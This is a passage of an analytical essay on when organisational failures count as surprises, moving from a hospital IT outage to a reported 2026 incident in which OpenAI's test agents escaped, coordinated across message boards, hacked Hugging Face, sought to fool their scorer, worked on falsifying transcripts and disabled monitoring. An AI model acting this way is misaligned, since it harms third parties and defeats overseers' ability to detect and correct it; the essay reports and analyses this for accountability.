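The effect of advance information is the least obvious of these. A hospital that learns on Monday that a network part will fail on Thursday buys a spare. But if it learns that its engineers cannot restart their own system, the news itself is the shock, because everyone believed they could.

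Wears and Webb studied a case that contained both kinds. Nearly all the computer systems at a large city teaching hospital failed shortly before midnight on a Monday and stayed down for 67 hours. The hospital cancelled two days of planned procedures, including 52 major ones, and diverted at least 70 ambulances. The direct cost was almost $4 million, though no patient is known to have been harmed.

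1. A network component broke, and staff replaced it.
2. The system would not restart. The failure had interacted with modules that an abandoned project had left behind, and nobody knew they were there. The project's aim had been to make the system more reliable.
3. Staff found that a second, unrelated component had also failed, and replaced that too.
4. The system still would not restart, because the same project had changed the permissions on the start-up files and nobody in the IT department could correct them.

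At first the hospital treated the failure as a situational surprise. Hardware breaks, and the hospital had lost all its computing once before, 13 years earlier. The permissions were a fundamental surprise to the IT department, which had believed it understood its system and that only sabotage could take away its highest level of access. The department's leaders began to wonder what else a long line of vendors and consultants had left behind.

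Most of the organisation never absorbed this second lesson. The hospital's review produced 104 points, mainly local and technical. IT leaders explained the permissions problem openly, but the full explanation took about 36 hours to emerge. By then people had accepted the broken part as the explanation, which was also much easier for senior managers to understand. A deeper inquiry seemed less urgent because the hospital had coped well, with finance staff carrying orders and results around the building by hand. A replacement system was also due to start arriving nine months later.

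This one case cannot show how often organisations mistake one kind of surprise for the other. But because a broken part is usually easier to find than a false belief, the case does give a reason to distrust the first explanation after a failure.

### Knowledge that nobody attended to

Somebody had changed the hospital's permissions and could have told the IT department. In *Clues, Cues and Complexity*, Cunha, Kamoche and Clegg argue that surprise in organisations reflects a lack of attention more than a lack of knowledge. Some members may know what to expect but not be in a position to be heard, in which case the organisation cannot use what they know. The three authors also allow for surprises that nobody inside could have known about, because the parts of a complex system interact in new ways.

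Their paper develops a concept and does not count cases. The older failures offer plenty of support for it. For example, lawyers advised in 2014 that Robodebt's averaging broke the law, and specialists had already written a fix for the Patriot's timing error. But investigators looked for such people after the event, and in a large organisation they can nearly always find one. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees and each voices one worry a year. After almost any failure, somebody will turn out to have predicted it. To judge whether managers should have listened, we need to know how specific the worry was and how it compared with the other 2,999.

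### Five questions

These points suggest a test for any claim that a failure came as a surprise.

1. Who was surprised? The board, the engineers and the supplier may each have known different things.
2. What surprised them: the event, its scale or its cause? Coca-Cola's managers expected New Coke to upset the cola market, and it did, but not in the way they had planned.
3. What had people written down beforehand? Hindsight cannot alter a dated email, though it can affect which emails people choose to quote.
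4. How many similar warnings came to nothing?
5. Who gains from claiming surprise, and who gains from denying it?

Investigators skip the fourth question most often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a security team gets 200 alerts a year and one of them precedes a $10 million disaster. Before the event, a typical alert has a 1 in 200 chance of being that one, so its expected harm is 0.005 × $10 million = $50,000. Checking an alert costs $500, so it is clearly worthwhile. Pausing the work costs $100,000, which is not worthwhile, since pausing for all 200 alerts would cost $20 million, twice as much as the disaster.

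The answer changes if the team can tell its alerts apart. Suppose only four of the 200 report that a program has gained administrator rights, including the one before the disaster.

| Which alerts count as similar | Number a year | Chance that one precedes the disaster | Expected harm | Check for $500? | Pause for $100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 200 | 0.5% | $50,000 | Yes | No |
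| Alerts about administrator rights | 4 | 25% | $2.5 million | Yes | Yes |

After a disaster, critics tend to compare the missed alert with a small group of alerts, and the people who missed it tend to compare it with a large one. Investigators can partly settle the disagreement by finding out how staff sorted alerts at the time. Whichever group is used, a team that did not check the alert has a poor excuse.

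### Applying the test to OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. When OpenAI disclosed this, it called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, also called it "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. They were probably right that nothing quite like it had happened before, but an event can be the first of its kind and still be foreseeable.

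The leaders of OpenAI's incident response seem to have been surprised, but some of their staff were much less so. A team had seen agents reach the internet in late May, and responders had identified the agents' message board on 27 June. Two employees had also given a more general warning months before the attack, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. They emailed top executives, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Reporters saw the messages, which are stronger evidence than a recollection. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them.

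Other written warnings are weaker evidence. California's attorney general points out that OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, but a warning that broad would fit almost any attack. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger thezvi lists many earlier escapes from test environments. He also notes that some warnings appeared in the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, the safety document OpenAI published with one of the models involved. The system card warnings would matter more, because they concern the same behaviour in a related model.

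Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many similar warnings came to nothing, because the company has not published how many alerts its hacking tests normally set off. OpenAI did, however, tell the attorney general about more than 80 losses of control in testing, and Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of problematic behaviour by agents. If most escapes did no harm, the responders of 27 June had some excuse for expecting another harmless one, but the company as a whole had little excuse for being surprised that agents escaped at all.

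OpenAI gains from claiming surprise, because a company that could not have foreseen the attack looks less careless. The phrase "state-of-the-art" also flatters its product. In the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers*, the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru describes companies "turning one's bad practices into marketing material". The attorney general has the opposite interest, because the state's case is much stronger if the attack was foreseeable.

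By late August OpenAI had partly conceded the point. It wrote in its technical report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. This admission goes against the company's interest, but the qualification is too generous to OpenAI, because the responders on 27 June could see without hindsight that something was wrong. Hindsight may explain, though, why the danger to other companies looks so obvious now.

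The claim of surprise therefore fails for the escape but is more convincing for the scale. OpenAI had planned for agents that worked alone, and hundreds worked together. That looks like a fundamental surprise, close to what John Downer calls an epistemic accident, although the case is weaker because the agents had been leaving one another messages since May.

### What an investigator got wrong

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, published a list of five things that she had got very wrong before the investigation began.

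| Subject | What Cotra had expected | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A few agents had escaped separately, or one had started several helpers | Hundreds of separate agents attacked together |
| Messages | Press reports of agents "leaving notes" were probably garbled | Agents used several message boards, and at least two places on the open internet |
| Goal | Agents wanted to steal the answers | Agents mostly wanted to learn how to fool the scorer |
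| Cooperation | Agents would not give up much for one another | Several agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks |
| Records | Agents would not make sophisticated attempts to cover up | Agents worked on ways to falsify their own transcripts |

Cotra's list is good evidence that the scale and the motive surprised informed people, because she studies AI risk for a living and had no reason to protect OpenAI. Hindsight bias tends to make people believe that they knew all along, and she listed her own errors despite it. However, those errors were about an attack that she already knew had happened, and she was relying on incomplete press reports, so the list does not show that an escape itself would have surprised her. She had also not seen the messages that OpenAI's own team saw in May, so her surprise excuses the company less than it might seem to.

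Cotra's forecast in the same piece needs separate evidence. She judged that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating people had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover beginning inside an AI company. She also thought that within six months, by early 2027, agents would probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", meaning that they could keep running covertly inside the company against its wishes. She did not predict a takeover by then.

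The investigation used transcripts and message logs to correct her five mistakes, but transcripts cannot confirm what future models will do. She had underestimated the agents on most of the five points, which is some reason to think that others underestimate them too. It is also a reason to expect further errors, which could either overestimate or underestimate the agents.

### The law on AI that acts alone

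A California statute limits one version of the claim of surprise. Under the state's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Legislators passed it in 2025 as AB 316, and the Assembly approved the final text 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists the technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as the main business groups against it.

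The statute preserves other defences and expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. If a company's AI agent deletes a customer's files, the company cannot argue in court that the agent decided to do this by itself. It can still argue that no careful developer would have expected the deletion, or that the customer had given the agent the wrong instructions. A company can therefore claim surprise, but it has to show that the surprise was reasonable.

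Two lawsuits over Hugging Face test this. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed the first on 29 September 2026. It wants a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission, and is not asking for damages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST cites AB 316 and relies on California's anti-hacking law, and that OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". As far as LASST knows, nobody hacked it. *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (California Political Review, 2026) reports that LASST claims the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident, and that its founder decided to act after Hugging Face indicated that it would not.

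According to Lotz, LASST also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness means deliberately not finding out about something one suspects. If LASST can prove it, OpenAI cannot rely on having been surprised. The published evidence shows staff who misjudged an alert and leaders who had not heard about a message board, which falls well short of wilful blindness.

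California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. In his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about the safety of its tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, and fines of $2,500 for each violation.

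California has a good case that an escape was foreseeable and a weaker one that the whole attack was. The difference may not matter much legally, because in ordinary American negligence law a defendant usually needs to have foreseen only the general kind of harm. But California is suing over nuisance and unfair competition, where the tests differ. The state also writes in its complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. This is doubtful, because in OpenAI's published timeline an alert on its own computers led staff to the connection.

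OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. That could weaken a defence based on surprise, because a problem so widely recognised is hard to call unforeseeable. But it depends on when the labs identified the problem, and Anthropic and Meta found their own breaches only after OpenAI's disclosure.

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court had ruled on California's claims by mid-November. The California Attorney General's Office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. If the case reaches the point where the parties must exchange evidence, the state could ask for the alert records, which would show how many similar warnings came to nothing. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) explain in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design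 With Consumer Laws* that eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October, but over harm to people who used ChatGPT.

### From ordinary failures to AI

Some people argue more generally that nobody should be surprised if organisations lose control of AI, because they already fail to control much simpler systems. This argument has three premises.

1. Large organisations sometimes lose control of ordinary computing systems.
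2. Advanced AI is harder to control than those systems.
3. The organisations that run AI are not so much better at control that they make up the difference.

The Knight Capital and Horizon cases establish the first premise. The second is plausible because AI agents, unlike ordinary software, can look for ways around a repair. The third has some support from OpenAI's response in June, when staff set aside an alert much as people at older firms had done. But a few bad decisions at one company cannot show what all AI developers are like.

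One reply is that most systems run well. Banks process huge numbers of payments correctly, and even many surprises are trivial. Cunha and colleagues give the example of a complication during surgery that the surgeons deal with successfully. The reply is right about any particular system, but it does not defeat the argument, because rare failures become likely somewhere if there are enough systems. Suppose that each system has a 0.1% chance a year of a serious loss of control, independently of the others. Among 1,000 such systems, the chance of at least one is

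$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

If each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, a failure somewhere is unsurprising when there are enough systems, but the managers of the one that failed can fairly say that the odds were 999 to 1 in their favour. The general argument is therefore not enough by itself to refute one organisation's claim of surprise, which also requires evidence about the warnings that organisation had.

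A second reply is that organisations reverse most failures within hours. That may well be true, since a fault that staff fix in ten minutes rarely makes the news. Nobody has good figures, because counts of outages usually leave out how long each one lasted. The well-known cases range from 45 minutes at Knight, which was already too long for the firm, to the years that Horizon's victims waited.

The reply is also weaker for AI because an AI system may interfere with recovery. Staff reverse an ordinary failure by observing the system and acting on it, and they can assume that it will not interfere. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents in use inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI did find out, and nothing in that report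 suggests that the agents had escaped for good. But a system that can disable its own monitoring can greatly delay the detection of a problem, and quick recoveries from older failures depended on fast detection.

The third reply is that organisations learn. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has promised more isolated test environments and more resources for stopping misbehaving models quickly. California Political Review reports that the company also paused training of its latest models in September, after cases involving US government websites became public. Such a pause is fairly strong evidence that a company can still act on its systems, because it is expensive.

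Organisations find the most important lessons the hardest to learn. The hospital case showed that an organisation can draw 104 lessons from a failure and miss the one that contradicts its view of itself. AI developers also have less time to apply a lesson than engineers in slower industries, and what they learn from one model may not hold for the next, as the case of OpenAI's sandbox showed.

Together, the premises make temporary losses of control over AI unsurprising, and several companies have already had them. The premises do not establish that a permanent loss is likely. None of the older failures was permanent, so they do not indicate how often a temporary loss would become permanent. An organisation can learn from a temporary loss because it can still change something afterwards.

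AI developers could make future claims of surprise much easier to judge. Before testing a new model, a company could write down which failures it expects, how large they might be and what evidence would make it stop, then give a dated copy to an outside assessor. If OpenAI had done this in June 2026, the record would show whether its staff had considered that agents might cooperate.
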